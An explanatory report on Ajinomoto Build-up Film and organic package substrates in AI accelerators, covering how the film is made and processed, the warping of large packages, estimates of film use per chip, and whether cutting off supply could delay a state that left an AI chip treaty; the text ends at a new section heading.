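# Build-up film and organic substrates as chokepoints in AI accelerator production

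## What is a package substrate, and why would it matter after a state left an AI agreement?

A package substrate is a small, dense, many-layered circuit board that sits directly under a computer chip and connects it to the larger board below. Almost every AI accelerator (a processor built for training or running AI models) rests on one. Inside the substrate, sheets of resin film separate the layers of copper wiring. Nearly all of that film comes from the Japanese company Ajinomoto and is known as Ajinomoto Build-up Film, or ABF. In *ABF*, the newsletter writer nikhs describes a near-monopoly in the film and a few substrate makers that can really serve the AI market.

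This concentration could matter if governments agreed to limit AI chips and one of them later left the agreement and began making accelerators in volume. The others could refuse to sell it film and substrates. The length of the resulting delay would depend on how much the departing state had stockpiled, how soon it could get a substitute working, and whether another part of its chip industry would have limited production anyway.

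### Inside an accelerator package

The top of the package holds logic chips, which do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. *DL-PIM* (2025) describes HBM as a vertical stack of memory dies on a base logic die that manages their operation. Through-silicon vias, which are vertical connections through the dies, carry signals and power up the stack.

Logic and memory exchange data over many short parallel wires that are too fine for an ordinary circuit board. Packaging firms therefore place both on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon that carries only wiring. *Occamy* (2025) describes a 432-core processor of the same name, with two logic chips and two memory stacks. It reports that the wires between logic and memory are 2.5 micrometres wide, repeat every 4.1 micrometres and run less than 5 millimetres.

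*PlaceIT* (2025) describes how the layers join. Tiny solder contacts called microbumps attach the chips to the top of the interposer. Through-silicon vias run down through the interposer, and larger solder bumps, called C4 bumps, attach its underside to the package substrate. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC sells this arrangement as Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, or CoWoS, in which the substrate is the part that contains the build-up film. Solder balls under the substrate connect the package to the circuit board.

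The substrate's first job is to spread contacts out. *An Open-Source Benchmark Suite of 3D-IC Testcases* (2026) gives representative contact spacings of about 45 micrometres on a silicon interposer and about 110 on an organic substrate, which has a body made of resin. On a square grid, that is roughly 490 contacts per square millimetre on the interposer and 80 on the substrate. Even 80 is far too many for the main circuit board, so the wiring inside the substrate fans out layer by layer until the contacts on the underside are spaced widely enough for ordinary assembly.

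A package substrate also delivers power and keeps the assembly flat. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026), which describes the Occamy hardware in more detail, lists three purposes for the board under the interposer: mechanical stability, signal fan-out, and steady power. Occamy is slightly unusual because its team soldered the interposer directly onto a 12-layer carrier board, through 1,399 pads spaced 650 micrometres apart. That board did the work a package substrate does in a commercial accelerator, but with much coarser contacts. Of the 2,011 contacts in its socket, 877 carry signals and more than half are for power and ground. The carrier also protects the interposer, which is fragile and 120 micrometres thick, when someone presses the assembly into a test socket.

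An organic substrate splits these duties between two materials. The core, in the middle, is a stiff sheet of resin reinforced with glass cloth, and it mainly keeps the substrate flat. Silicon expands less than resin or copper when it warms up. A substrate that expands much more than the chips above it will bend and crack the solder joints, so engineers look for core materials with a low coefficient of thermal expansion (CTE). The second material, build-up film, goes on both faces of the core, between the copper layers. Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material*, from June 2026, describes it as insulation between the wiring layers. The film also gives the manufacturer a thin, smooth surface for copper lines finer than a glass-reinforced board would allow.

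Changing what sits above the substrate does not remove the need for it. *PlaceIT* describes cheaper designs in which the chips sit directly on the organic substrate, and others in which a small silicon bridge links neighbouring chips. In all of them, C4 bumps still connect down to a substrate. *FoldedHexaTorus* (2025) notes that organic substrates have established supply chains and are not bound by the reticle limit, the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, so they can carry larger systems than a silicon interposer can. Their weakness is the wide spacing of the C4 bumps, which limits traffic between chips. An interposer solves this problem but still sits on a substrate.

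### The withdrawal scenario

No agreement limiting AI chips exists. The United States and China are preparing an AI safety dialogue. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (July 2026) reports that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risk, and that Washington's new evaluation process is voluntary and contested. There are many proposals for an agreement, though, and some include full treaty text.

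The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours halting work towards superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban AI training runs above 10^24 operations. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators would have to house it in a monitored facility. Chip production would continue under supervision. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping existing chips and the supply chain behind them, and they acknowledge that a defecting country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep both because they want people to retain the benefits of existing AI, and because they think inspectors can track chips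 and verify how they are used.

That choice leaves working factories in place, and the scenario starts from them. A member state makes permitted chips in declared plants under inspection. It announces that it is leaving, expels the inspectors and switches the plants to making accelerators. The remaining members then cut off its supply of film and substrates. The scenario assumes that the state can make logic chips, and can make or obtain HBM, at some scale. If it could do neither, the lack of chips and memory would limit it more than a shortage of film.

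Scher and colleagues write that it would be "especially concerning" if a country joined the agreement, built up an AI chip supply chain and then withdrew. Their text therefore requires the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to approve every transfer of chipmaking equipment by consensus, after weighing the risk that the recipient will leave. The Council can also cap annual chip production so that no member can stockpile accelerators before leaving. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and in that time hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

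A state that obeyed that clause would have no machines to supply, so a film embargo would be pointless. The embargo matters if the state defies the clause, or if governments sign a treaty with a weaker one. Either could happen. Scher and colleagues themselves cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme through years of sanctions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a notice period of only 4 months and assumes that members cannot switch off one another's hardware.

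Twelve months' notice gives the remaining members time to organise a supply cut-off, but it also gives the departing state time to buy film, unless suppliers stop selling to it when it announces its withdrawal. The production cap in the Scher draft applies to finished chips, so a member could stockpile film in cold storage and the film would not count towards the cap.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Gan, gives a sense of how much a delay is worth. It models two rivals who pause frontier AI together while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. In the worked example, the weaker country starts six months behind. If it broke the pause at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. After two years of pause it would need 5.74 months, because it would have much more hardware. Once the time available to respond falls below 6.89 months,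 the agreement is no longer worth what it takes to deter a breakout. The inputs are illustrative, several of them drawn from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the model tracks AI capability but does not include factories. Still, against windows of six to twelve months, a cut-off that gained three months would help considerably, while three weeks would make little difference. A cut-off would also hold back only new chips, since those already in the state's data centres would keep running.

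### What the proposals would monitor

Article VI of the Scher draft covers chip production. The monitored activities are HBM and logic chip fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. The commentary adds key inputs such as extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns and come only from the Dutch firm ASML. The articles on definitions, production monitoring and withdrawal do not name build-up films or substrates.

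The operative rules probably don't cover the film, although the words "key inputs" could be read to include it. The ban on unauthorised transfers applies to chips and to chip manufacturing equipment, and Article II defines the latter as equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips. A plating line in a substrate factory might just qualify as packaging equipment, but a roll of resin film would not, because it is a consumable. The text leaves the complete equipment list to an annex that nobody has written, so the gap would be easy to close. As the text stands, though, a member could go on shipping film to a state that had left.

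Other proposals follow the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight proposals into categories. Six of the eight include tracking of chip production and two include export controls on fabrication equipment, but no category covers packaging materials. Their account of the supply chain stops at CoWoS, where they say TSMC has no rival at comparable scale or yield. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would work through the companies that sell chip design software and the few that fabricate advanced chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) focuses on measures further downstream, with custody records for chips, cameras in data centres and inspections for undeclared clusters.

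*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) comes closest to mentioning build-up film. It lists restrictions on equipment and on "material inputs (e.g., silicon wafers)" among the tools for controlling chip manufacture, and rates the technology for doing so as of medium readiness. Film would count as a material input, though the paper does not mention it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats the concentration of the chip supply chain as something governments should try to preserve, but the inputs it singles out are again HBM and EUV machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the word "substrate" in its executive summary, but only figuratively, to describe chips as the substrate of AI development.

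Most of these proposals concern detection, and film is a poor marker for that, so its absence from them means little. According to DIGITIMES Asia's *AI chip boom strains ABF substrate supply chain* (May 2026), ABF substrates also go into high-end central processors and networking chips, so an inspector can infer little about accelerators from a delivery of film. HBM is a much better marker, and Scher and colleagues suggest using it to recognise AI chips. An input that is useless to inspectors can still be worth withholding, because denial depends on whether the state can do without the input or make it at home. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) devotes a section to the idea that strict governance of even one part of the AI value chain can be useful, but none of these works applies that idea to film.

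### Concentrated supplier, binding constraint

Writers on AI governance often conclude, with too little support, that whoever controls an input made by only one company controls AI chips. Concentration describes who sells an input, and so how few governments would have to agree to refuse supply. The binding constraint is the input that limits output at a given moment, and it may have many sellers or few. If a factory has film for 100,000 packages and memory for 20,000, it will make 20,000 accelerators, and more film will not raise that number, however many companies sell it.

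A single supplier's refusal therefore delays a buildup only if the state runs out of the product before a substitute is ready and nothing else limits production as much during the gap. In an invented example, a state has nine months of film at its planned rate of production and needs fifteen months to qualify a replacement, which means testing it and running trial production until the packages prove reliable. If film were the only constraint, production would stop for six months. But if the state's memory plants could supply only a third of what the plan requires for the first two and a half years, the film would last twenty-seven months. The replacement would be ready a year before the film ran out, so the cut-off would not delay the buildup.

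In the 2026 market, the most concentrated input to AI chips may not be the scarcest. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found that AI chip manufacturing was becoming a binding constraint on the growth of computing power, with American AI companies unable to buy all the chips they wanted. DIGITIMES Asia placed the next bottleneck in ABF substrates, after wafer fabrication and HBM. Yet Ajinomoto, essentially the only maker of the film used in these substrates, says it can meet demand through 2030, as Digital Today reported in June. That is a forecast from a supplier with reasons to reassure its customers. If it holds, the film is in better supply than the substrates, which have several makers.

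All of that evidence comes from open trade, where the question is whether the supplier can make enough. After a cut-off, the departing state would get none of Ajinomoto's film, however much the company could make, and plentiful supply beforehand mostly means that the state would have found it easy to stockpile. Other steps could also take longer than film. Finke puts the fastest completed construction of a frontier data centre at around 4 months and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build at 12 months, although a state that had to give a year's notice could put up the buildings before it left. The remaining members would presumably also withhold lithography machines and HBM, and if a shortage of either limited production first, withholding film would matter less.

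## How is build-up film made into a substrate, and what makes it hard to copy?

Build-up film reaches a substrate factory as a cold roll of partly cured plastic. Its maker mixes epoxy resin, silica powder and a hardener into a liquid called varnish. The hardener links the resin molecules into a solid network. In *Polymers in Electronic Packaging*, the polymer engineer Jeffrey Gotro (2018) describes how a machine coats the varnish onto a polyester carrier sheet 38 micrometres thick, an oven dries it, and a polypropylene cover goes on top. The resin layer between the carrier and the cover is 10 to 100 micrometres thick.

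The varnish already contains the hardener, so the factory adds nothing later to make the film set. Drying leaves the film solid enough to wind onto a roll, but it still softens and flows when a press heats it. Full curing takes about 90 minutes at 180 to 190°C. The same reaction happens slowly at room temperature, so the film has to stay cold until the factory uses it.

Taiyo Ink's *Zaristo 125G* (2016), the data sheet for a comparable Japanese film, gives a tentative shelf life of 365 days in the dark below -15°C. A roll needs more than four hours to thaw, in a closed pack to prevent condensation, and the factory must then use it within 48 hours. If ABF ages at about that rate, a state planning to leave an agreement could not stockpile five years of film. Even if a memory shortage cut film use to a third of its normal rate, a nine-month stock would not last twenty-seven months, because the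 rolls would expire after twelve.

The state could get around this by laminating the film early and storing finished substrates, since cured resin no longer ages in the same way, or by using colder freezers. A common rule of thumb is that a reaction runs half as fast for every 10°C of cooling, so film that lasts one year at -15°C would last four at -35°C. Only a trial would show whether film that old still laminated well. Some rolls would probably also work past the date on the data sheet, which is the manufacturer's guarantee.

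### From seasoning to circuit boards

Ajinomoto, best known for monosodium glutamate, began looking in the 1970s for other uses for its amino acid chemistry, among them resins and coatings for electronics. Substrate makers at the time insulated their boards with a liquid ink. The Porter Prize's *Winners / Selection Rationale* (2012), a case study for a Japanese business strategy award, lists the drawbacks: a factory could coat only one face at a time, the surface dried unevenly, and dirt settled on it while it was wet.

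According to Ajinomoto Health & Nutrition North America's *Pioneering Amino Acid Technologies in Computers*, a processor maker asked for a film in 1996, and a team under the researcher Shigeo Nakamura developed one in four months. Nakamura picked a resin that needed deep refrigeration, then spent weekends at a machine builder's plant working out how to laminate it. According to the Porter Prize study, Ajinomoto started the project in the early 1990s and invested for about ten years before the leading processor maker accepted the film in 1999. The study also credits the idea of a film to a circuit board manufacturer. The two accounts are compatible if the four months covered only the film itself, though about three years still passed between the request and adoption.

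The film that went on sale in 1999 held copper well and had a low dielectric constant. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2022) adds that it withstood the 260 to 280°C needed for lead-free solder and came out flat when pressed at low pressure.

Before 1999, the leading processor maker changed its insulation supplier with each new model, in 1993, 1995 and 1997. It then bought only from Ajinomoto for the next seven models. So the industry has replaced this material quickly before, but circuit lines were much coarser then, and each change coincided with a new product.

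### How a factory adds a layer

The older way to make a circuit board is to cover it with copper and etch away whatever the design does not need. The etchant also cuts sideways under the edges of the lines, which destroys very fine ones. The Porter Prize study puts the limit of this subtractive method at 75 micrometres. The semi-additive process, which plates copper only where a line is needed, lowered that to 15 micrometres. Ajinomoto Fine-Techno USA's product brochure *"Ajinomoto Build-up Film" (ABF)* (2021) shows lines 5 micrometres wide with 5-micrometre gaps.

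Taiyo Ink's data sheet gives settings for most of the sequence on its own film. The factory starts with a core that already has copper wiring and etches about 1 micrometre off the copper so that resin will grip it. Altium's *Newer PCB Materials* includes half an hour of drying at 130°C before the film goes on. A vacuum laminator then presses film onto both faces of the core, removing air that would otherwise leave bubbles between the copper lines. Taiyo's recipe uses 70°C and 0.5 megapascals, with a second press to flatten the surface. Each pressing takes about a minute.

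Workers peel off the carrier sheet and cure the resin in an oven, at 180°C for 30 minutes in Taiyo's example. A laser then drills blind holes, called vias, down to the copper below. In Taiyo's example, three 20-microsecond pulses open a hole 65 micrometres wide at the top through 40 micrometres of resin.

Drilling leaves a smear of resin on the copper at the bottom of each hole, which would block the electrical connection. The factory removes it in three baths. The first swells the resin, the second attacks it with a permanganate solution for 20 minutes at 80°C, and the third neutralises the leftover permanganate. The permanganate also etches tiny pits across the surface of the film, which anchor the copper added later.

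Resin does not conduct electricity, so it cannot be electroplated until it has a conductive coating. The factory first coats the surface with a catalyst, then dips the panel in a bath that deposits a very thin layer of copper by chemical reaction, without electric current. This seed layer covers everything, including the walls of the holes. The factory then covers the copper with a light-sensitive resist, exposes it to light through a pattern, and develops it to open channels where the wiring will run.

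The panel goes into an electroplating tank, where current passes through the seed layer and copper grows in the channels and vias. At Taiyo's setting of 2 amperes per square decimetre, Faraday's law of electrolysis gives about 0.44 micrometres of copper a minute, so a line 15 micrometres thick needs 34 minutes. The factory then strips the resist and gives the panel a brief flash etch, which dissolves the seed layer between the lines and takes only a little copper off the lines themselves. A final hour at 190°C relieves stress in the metal.

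These steps produce one layer on each face, and the factory repeats them for each additional layer. The timed steps in Taiyo's recipe, with 34 minutes of plating, add up to nearly four hours per round, not counting drilling, patterning, rinsing or waiting. A substrate with eight film layers on each side would need eight rounds, or about 30 hours of treatment, and a defect in the eighth layer would ruin the seven beneath it.

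### What the published properties control

Ajinomoto sells several grades of film, and the brochure gives figures for four of them, with electrical values measured at 5.8 gigahertz. The brochure shows roughness only in microscope images, so the roughness value comes from Taiyo's film.

| Film | Thermal expansion (ppm per °C) | Glass transition (°C) | Dielectric constant | Dielectric loss | Roughness after cleaning (µm) |
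|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABF GX92 | 39 | 168 | 3.2 | 0.018 | – |
| ABF GX-T31 | 23 | 172 | 3.4 | 0.014 | – |
| ABF GZ41 | 20 | 198 | 3.3 | 0.0074 | – |
| ABF GL | 20 | 171 | 3.3 | 0.0044 | – |
| Zaristo 125G | 25–30 | 165–175 | – | – | 0.35–0.45 |

The two companies used different test methods and temperature ranges, so small differences between their columns mean little.

Thermal expansion affects how much the package bends and how hard the layers pull on one another. Cured resin turns from glassy to rubbery at its glass transition temperature, above which it expands much more per degree. Taiyo's film expands by 25 to 30 parts per million per degree below its transition and by 95 to 105 above it. Soldering is done at around 260°C, so all five films turn rubbery during package assembly.

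The dielectric constant sets the speed of signals, which travel at the speed of light divided by its square root. At 3.3 that is 55% of light speed, and the grades barely differ. Dielectric loss, the share of a signal's energy that the resin turns into heat, varies far more. For a wire surrounded by the film, the loss in decibels per metre is

8.69 × π × f × √Dk × Df / c

where f is the frequency, Dk the dielectric constant, Df the dielectric loss and c the speed of light. Take a 5-centimetre trace at 28 gigahertz, roughly what a 112-gigabit-per-second link requires, and assume the 5.8-gigahertz values still hold there. GX92 would cost the signal 4.1 decibels and GL 1.0. The far end would receive 39% of the power in the first film and 79% in the second, before any loss in the copper.

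Roughness increases the signal loss in the copper. High-frequency current runs in a thin skin at the surface of a conductor, about 0.4 micrometres deep in copper at 28 gigahertz. Taiyo's film has an average roughness of about the same size, so the current follows the bumps, which lengthens its path and wastes power. Rough surfaces also hold seed copper in their pits, so the flash etch has to run longer and removes more copper from the fine lines.

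### Why one improvement spoils another

The direct way to reduce expansion is to add silica, which hardly expands. If the resin alone expands by 65 parts per million per degree and silica by 0.5, a crude volume-weighted average implies that GX92, at 39, is about 40% silica by volume and GX-T31, at 23, is about 65%. The true fractions are probably lower, because the stiff particles also limit how much the resin around them expands.

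That much silica powder also affects the film's other properties. Gotro compared the GX grades and found that those with lower thermal expansion were stiffer, stretched less before breaking and had a slightly higher dielectric constant, which is consistent with a higher filler content. Gotro also notes that filler makes laser drilling harder. Filler can weaken adhesion too, because permanganate etches resin but not silica. A surface with less resin forms fewer good pits to anchor the copper, and loosened silica particles can come away with the copper.

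Smoothness also reduces adhesion when copper grips the film through pits in its surface, because shallower pits hold the copper less firmly. Peeling a one-centimetre-wide strip of copper off Taiyo's film, which has a roughness of 0.35 to 0.45 micrometres, takes 5 to 6 newtons.

Much of the research on these films aims to make copper stick strongly to a smooth surface. A US patent, *Resin Composition Adhesive Film and Prepreg Containing the Same*, combines a cyanate ester resin with a particular epoxy to get low roughness, enough peel strength, and good electrical and thermal properties. In *Cured body and multilayered substrate*, a patent owned by Sekisui Chemical, Hayashi, Baba and Nishimura (2020) add a polyimide for the same purpose. To get around the problem, Ajinomoto has sold a film that comes with a layer of evaporated copper 0.1 to 2 micrometres thick. The copper is smooth from the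 start, but the laser then has to cut through it.

A factory that switches between two films from the same company may have to change its curing cycle. The GZ series includes cyanate ester, which lowers dielectric loss, stiffens the cured film and raises its glass transition temperature, to 198°C in GZ41. Gotro writes that the curing temperature should exceed the final glass transition temperature, because otherwise the resin turns glassy and the reaction stalls. By that rule, a 180°C oven is hot enough for GX92 but too cool for GZ41.

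### Why large packages bend more

Silicon expands by about 4 parts per million per degree and an organic substrate by about 15 (Yip, Tsai and colleagues, 2023, *2.5D MCM (Multi-chip Module) Technology Development for Advanced Package*). The two are joined at high temperature and then cool together. *Core Crack Mitigation in Semiconductor Substrates* (Kindaichi, Takahashi and colleagues, 2025) simulates a package with a die 50 millimetres across and assumes the package is free of stress at 190°C.

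Cooling from 190 to 25°C is a drop of 165 degrees, and for each degree the substrate shrinks 11 parts per million more than the silicon. At the edge of the die, 25 millimetres from the centre, an unattached substrate would shrink 45 micrometres more than the silicon (0.000011 × 165 × 25 millimetres). At the corner, 35 millimetres from the centre, the difference is 64 micrometres. The solder bumps that Yip and colleagues studied are only 60 to 90 micrometres tall, so a corner bump would lean sideways by most of its height if nothing else gave way. For a die 20 millimetres across, the corner difference is 26 micrometres. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for a very large AI processor, also describes this movement as growing linearly with distance from the centre.

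In a real package the underfill, a resin that fills the gap around the bumps, ties the layers together and the whole assembly bends. Bending grows faster than sideways movement. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Floorplet*, use a formula from earlier work whose main part is

w(x) ≈ C × Δα × ΔT × x² / 2

Here, w is the difference in height between the centre and a point at distance x, Δα is the difference in expansion, ΔT is the temperature change, and C depends on the stiffness and thickness of the layers. The full formula subtracts a correction that stays below a fixed size at any package width, so the squared term dominates in large packages, and doubling their width makes the edge rise or fall about four times as far.

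Yip and colleagues measured 198 micrometres of bending at room temperature in a package 85 millimetres square, even with a copper ring to stiffen it. At 250°C it bent 153 micrometres the other way. A package 120 millimetres wide with the same room-temperature curvature would bend by about 395 micrometres, and one 50 millimetres wide by about 70.

Low-expansion cores reduce this bending but can cause cracks. Resonac, the Japanese materials company where Kindaichi and colleagues work, sells a core that expands by 4.5 to 6.5 parts per million per degree. Build-up film expands several times as much, so when the substrate cools, the film and its copper shrink more than the core and pull at the core's corners. Kindaichi and colleagues found that raising the core's expansion eased this stress but increased bending. Changing the core resin so that it expanded about equally in all directions worked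 better. After 500 sudden changes between -65 and 120°C, those cores cracked 42% less often than cores whose resin expanded 1.8 times as much through the thickness as along the sheet.

A new film affects parts that its maker does not supply. Sixteen layers of film, assuming 30 micrometres each, total 480 micrometres, compared with 800 for the core in Kindaichi and colleagues' model. Film is soft compared with copper and glass, so it pulls on the package less than its thickness suggests, but packages are sensitive to small changes. When Yip and colleagues replaced two of the four memory stacks on each interposer with blank silicon, bending at room temperature rose by about a quarter and the underfill cracked within 200 temperature cycles. The package passed its tests only after they halved the interposer's thickness and made the bumps taller.

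### Why a matching data sheet is not enough

Taiyo Ink's processing instructions for its film name another company at almost every step. MEC supplies the etching solution, Nichigo-Morton the laminator, Hitachi Via the laser, Atotech the desmear and electroplating baths, and Uyemura the chemical copper. Taiyo Ink tells customers to adjust lamination, curing, drilling and plating to their own machines, and warns that too much curing can alter the film as easily as too little. It does not guarantee the listed results.

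Equipment and chemical makers also tune their products to the film. DuPont's *Circuposit™ SAP8000 Electroless Copper* is a plating bath designed for the low-roughness insulation in large processor substrates. *Ajinomoto Build-Up Film® (ABF) ICP Applications*, from the laser company MKS, shows separate drilling results for three Ajinomoto grades. Mitsubishi Electric worked with Ajinomoto, the University of Tokyo and the laser firm Spectronics on holes only about 3 micrometres wide, and they presented the work in 2024.

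These settings also depend on one another. *Adhesion Study between Electroless Seed Layers and Build-up Dielectric Film Substrates* tested adhesion after 0 to 30 minutes of desmear, with the final cure either before or after electroplating. A substitute film could have the same thermal expansion and dielectric loss as GX92 but a resin that dissolves faster in permanganate. Twenty minutes in the old bath would then leave its surface too rough. A shorter bath might fix the roughness but leave smear at the bottom of the vias, which the factory could remove only by changing the laser settings or the chemistry. The factory could not predict these problems from a table of the cured film's properties.

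A single grade name may cover several products. When the testing company SGS checked GX92 for hazardous substances, Ajinomoto listed seven coded versions on the sample (SGS, 2023). These could differ only in minor ways, such as the carrier sheet or roll format, but according to the Porter Prize study, Ajinomoto customises its film for each customer and makes it to order.

### What is patented, secret and published

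The order of the process steps, the general chemistry and the main properties of several films are public. Taiyo's data sheet also gives temperatures, times and the names of the baths. An engineer could set up a first trial from these sources.

Patents give more detail, but in wide ranges. *Resin composition* (Okuyama, 2026), a patent assigned to Ajinomoto, claims an epoxy with metal-binding groups, 60 to 95% filler by mass and 1 to 20% elastomer. At ordinary densities for silica and epoxy, the filler would take up from a little under half to about nine-tenths of the volume, and films across that range would behave quite differently. Some patent applications also cover manufacturing details. GlobalData's profile of Ajinomoto on the trade site Just Drinks describes one that limits aromatic solvents to 9% of the solvent in the resin sheet.

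Patents would do little to stop a government from copying the film after withdrawing from a treaty on AI chips. They last about 20 years from filing, so any that Ajinomoto filed before the film's 1999 launch have expired, and a government defying the treaty would be unlikely to halt production because of the newer ones. It could also use the technical information that the patents disclose.

The exact formulation of each grade is secret, and so is the skill of making it consistently. Gotro notes that Ajinomoto does not disclose the precise resins, hardeners and fillers, or the temperatures at which the film dries. A chemist can learn much about the film's contents by analysing a cured sample, but much less about how the maker dispersed the filler or kept specks and bubbles out of kilometres of film. The knowledge is also spread over several companies. In 2012 Ajinomoto made only the varnish,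 which a partner coated to make the film, and each substrate maker holds the settings for its own production lines.

A state whose plants already used ABF would know the settings for it. The state would have to work out many of them again for another film, and it could begin the trials needed to do so before announcing its withdrawal.

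## How much film and substrate does an AI accelerator use?

A large AI accelerator uses roughly a third of a square metre of build-up film, perhaps fifteen times as much as a PC processor. It uses more because its substrate is bigger, has more layers and is harder to make without faults, and the film in a faulty substrate is lost. The figures for substrate size, layer count and fault rate are uncertain because chip companies rarely publish them.

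### Package sizes and layer counts

Many of the available figures come from Palliser Capital's presentation *味の素の価値の最大化* ("Maximising Ajinomoto's value", 2026). Palliser is one of Ajinomoto's 25 largest shareholders and wants the company to raise the film's price, so it has an interest in showing that demand is growing fast. An anonymous web page, *Advanced Packaging & Substrates*, gives much higher layer counts, along with substrate areas that it credits to STF Research. GeekRadar's *Intel's 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) reports that Intel itself has announced an AI package about 120 millimetres square and has started making the first batches.

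| Package | Size (mm) | Area (mm²) | Layers | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel PC processor | 42.5 × 37.5 | 1,594 | 10 | Investor's estimate |
| Nvidia Hopper (2022) | 55 × 55 | 3,025 | 12 | Investor's estimate; STF gives the same area |
| Nvidia Blackwell (2024) | 80 × 75 | 6,000 | 14 | Investor's estimate; STF gives 5,625 mm², the anonymous page 20–24 layers |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin (2026) | – | 8,100 | 28–32 or more | STF's area; the anonymous page's layer count |
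| Intel AI package (December 2026) | about 120 × 120 | about 14,400 | – | Announced |
| Huawei Ascend | – | – | – | No public figure known |

None of these is a published measurement. Huawei's Ascend roadmap, as reproduced by the Chinese broker Shenwan Hongyuan, lists the 950 series for 2026, the 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for late 2028, but gives no package dimensions. The range of package sizes from Nvidia's Hopper to Vera Rubin is probably the best stand-in for Ascend's.

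The layer counts may disagree partly because people count different things. Eight rounds of processing leave sixteen sheets of film, and at least eighteen layers of copper if the core has two of its own. nikhs says a PC substrate goes through about six rounds and a current accelerator's substrate goes through eighteen or more. Eighteen rounds would leave 36 sheets of film, but nikhs may mean eighteen layers.

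The claim in Palliser's presentation that film use per chip has grown more than tenfold depends on a 155 × 75 millimetre, 18-layer package for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, relayed a report that Nvidia had dropped the four-die version over manufacturing concerns. The increase from a PC processor to Blackwell is about fivefold on Palliser's numbers, before accounting for yield.

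Substrates are likely to keep growing. Song (2026), in *'Insulating Film' Emerges as a New Bottleneck for AI Chips*, reports that those for next-generation chips such as Nvidia's Feynman, due in 2028, should have three to five times the area of 2026 products. Intel has shown a test package 240 millimetres square, though SemiAnalysis saw severe warping in the sample on display.

### From panel to film

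Substrate factories work on large panels and cut them up at the end. Song cites figures from the Korean broker Meritz Securities for a panel 515 millimetres square, which gives about 270 substrates of 830 square millimetres but only about 20 of 10,000. Most of the drop is due to the larger substrate's area, which is 12 times that of the smaller one and would alone cut the count to about 22. Extra waste at the edges accounts for the remaining loss of two or so.

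The film needed for one good substrate is

panel area × film layers / (units per panel × yield)

With 18 film layers, the 0.265-square-metre panel takes 4.77 square metres of film. It holds 20 of the 10,000-square-millimetre substrates, of which 14 work at a yield of 70%. Each working substrate therefore requires about 0.34 square metres of film, and a million accelerators require about 340,000 square metres.

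| Film layers | 50% yield | 70% yield | 80% yield | 90% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.32 m² | 0.23 m² | 0.20 m² | 0.18 m² |
| 18 | 0.48 m² | 0.34 m² | 0.30 m² | 0.27 m² |
| 24 | 0.64 m² | 0.45 m² | 0.40 m² | 0.35 m² |
| 30 | 0.80 m² | 0.57 m² | 0.50 m² | 0.44 m² |

Film use rises in proportion to the layer count. It also rises as yield falls, and more steeply when yield is already low. A fall in yield from 90% to 80% adds an eighth to the film needed per good substrate, while a fall from 70% to 50% adds two-fifths. A state whose factories had never made substrates this large might begin with a yield well below 50%. At 20%, each good 18-layer substrate would take 1.2 square metres of film.

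The published yields are thin. Palliser puts the yield of large, many-layered substrates at about 80%, while nikhs gives 90 to 95% for organic substrates in general. Both could be right. If flaws fall at random, the chance that a substrate has none is

Y = exp(−k × A × L)

where A is its area, L its number of layers and k the rate of flaws. Suppose a Blackwell substrate with 14 layers yields 80%. The same rate of flaws would give 96% for the PC processor and 91% for Hopper, but only 62% for a 10,000-square-millimetre substrate with 18 layers. That would raise the worked example from 0.34 to 0.39 square metres. Real factories learn to remove their commonest flaws, so the formula is probably too harsh on a mature product, but it does suggest that 70% is a reasonable assumption for a package this size.

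The estimate could instead be too high, because it may count faulty units twice. Twenty-five squares, each 100 millimetres on a side, would just fit on a bare panel, with almost no room for borders and saw cuts. Meritz's figure of 20 may allow for those, or it may already exclude faulty units. If it excludes them, dividing by yield again is a mistake and the answer is 0.24.

The calculation also leaves out losses after the substrate leaves the factory. If one accelerator in ten fails after the chips are attached, the state needs 11% more substrates. Counterpoint Research notes that newer designs put components inside the substrate, and that one bad component can mean scrapping the whole package.

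These estimates for actual products assume that substrates cover 75% of the panel, as in Meritz's larger example, and that yield is 92% for a PC processor and Hopper and 80% for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On those assumptions, a PC processor needs 0.023 square metres of film, Hopper 0.053 and Blackwell 0.14. Vera Rubin needs 0.24 with 18 layers and about 0.4 with 30. The 18-layer result is close to Counterpoint's rule of thumb that an AI chip uses roughly ten times as much film as an ordinary PC chip. The worked example's 0.34 square metres falls between the two Vera Rubin results, so it is a fair planning figure for a large accelerator but too high for one the size of Hopper.

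A state short of film could therefore build smaller packages. Four Hopper-sized substrates use about 0.21 square metres of film in total, slightly less than one 18-layer Vera Rubin substrate, even though their combined area is 50% larger. Links would be slower, because signals that had stayed inside one package would have to cross a circuit board. Weaker chips would increase film use, since a state that needed two accelerators to do the work of one would need two substrates.

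### The other chips in a cluster

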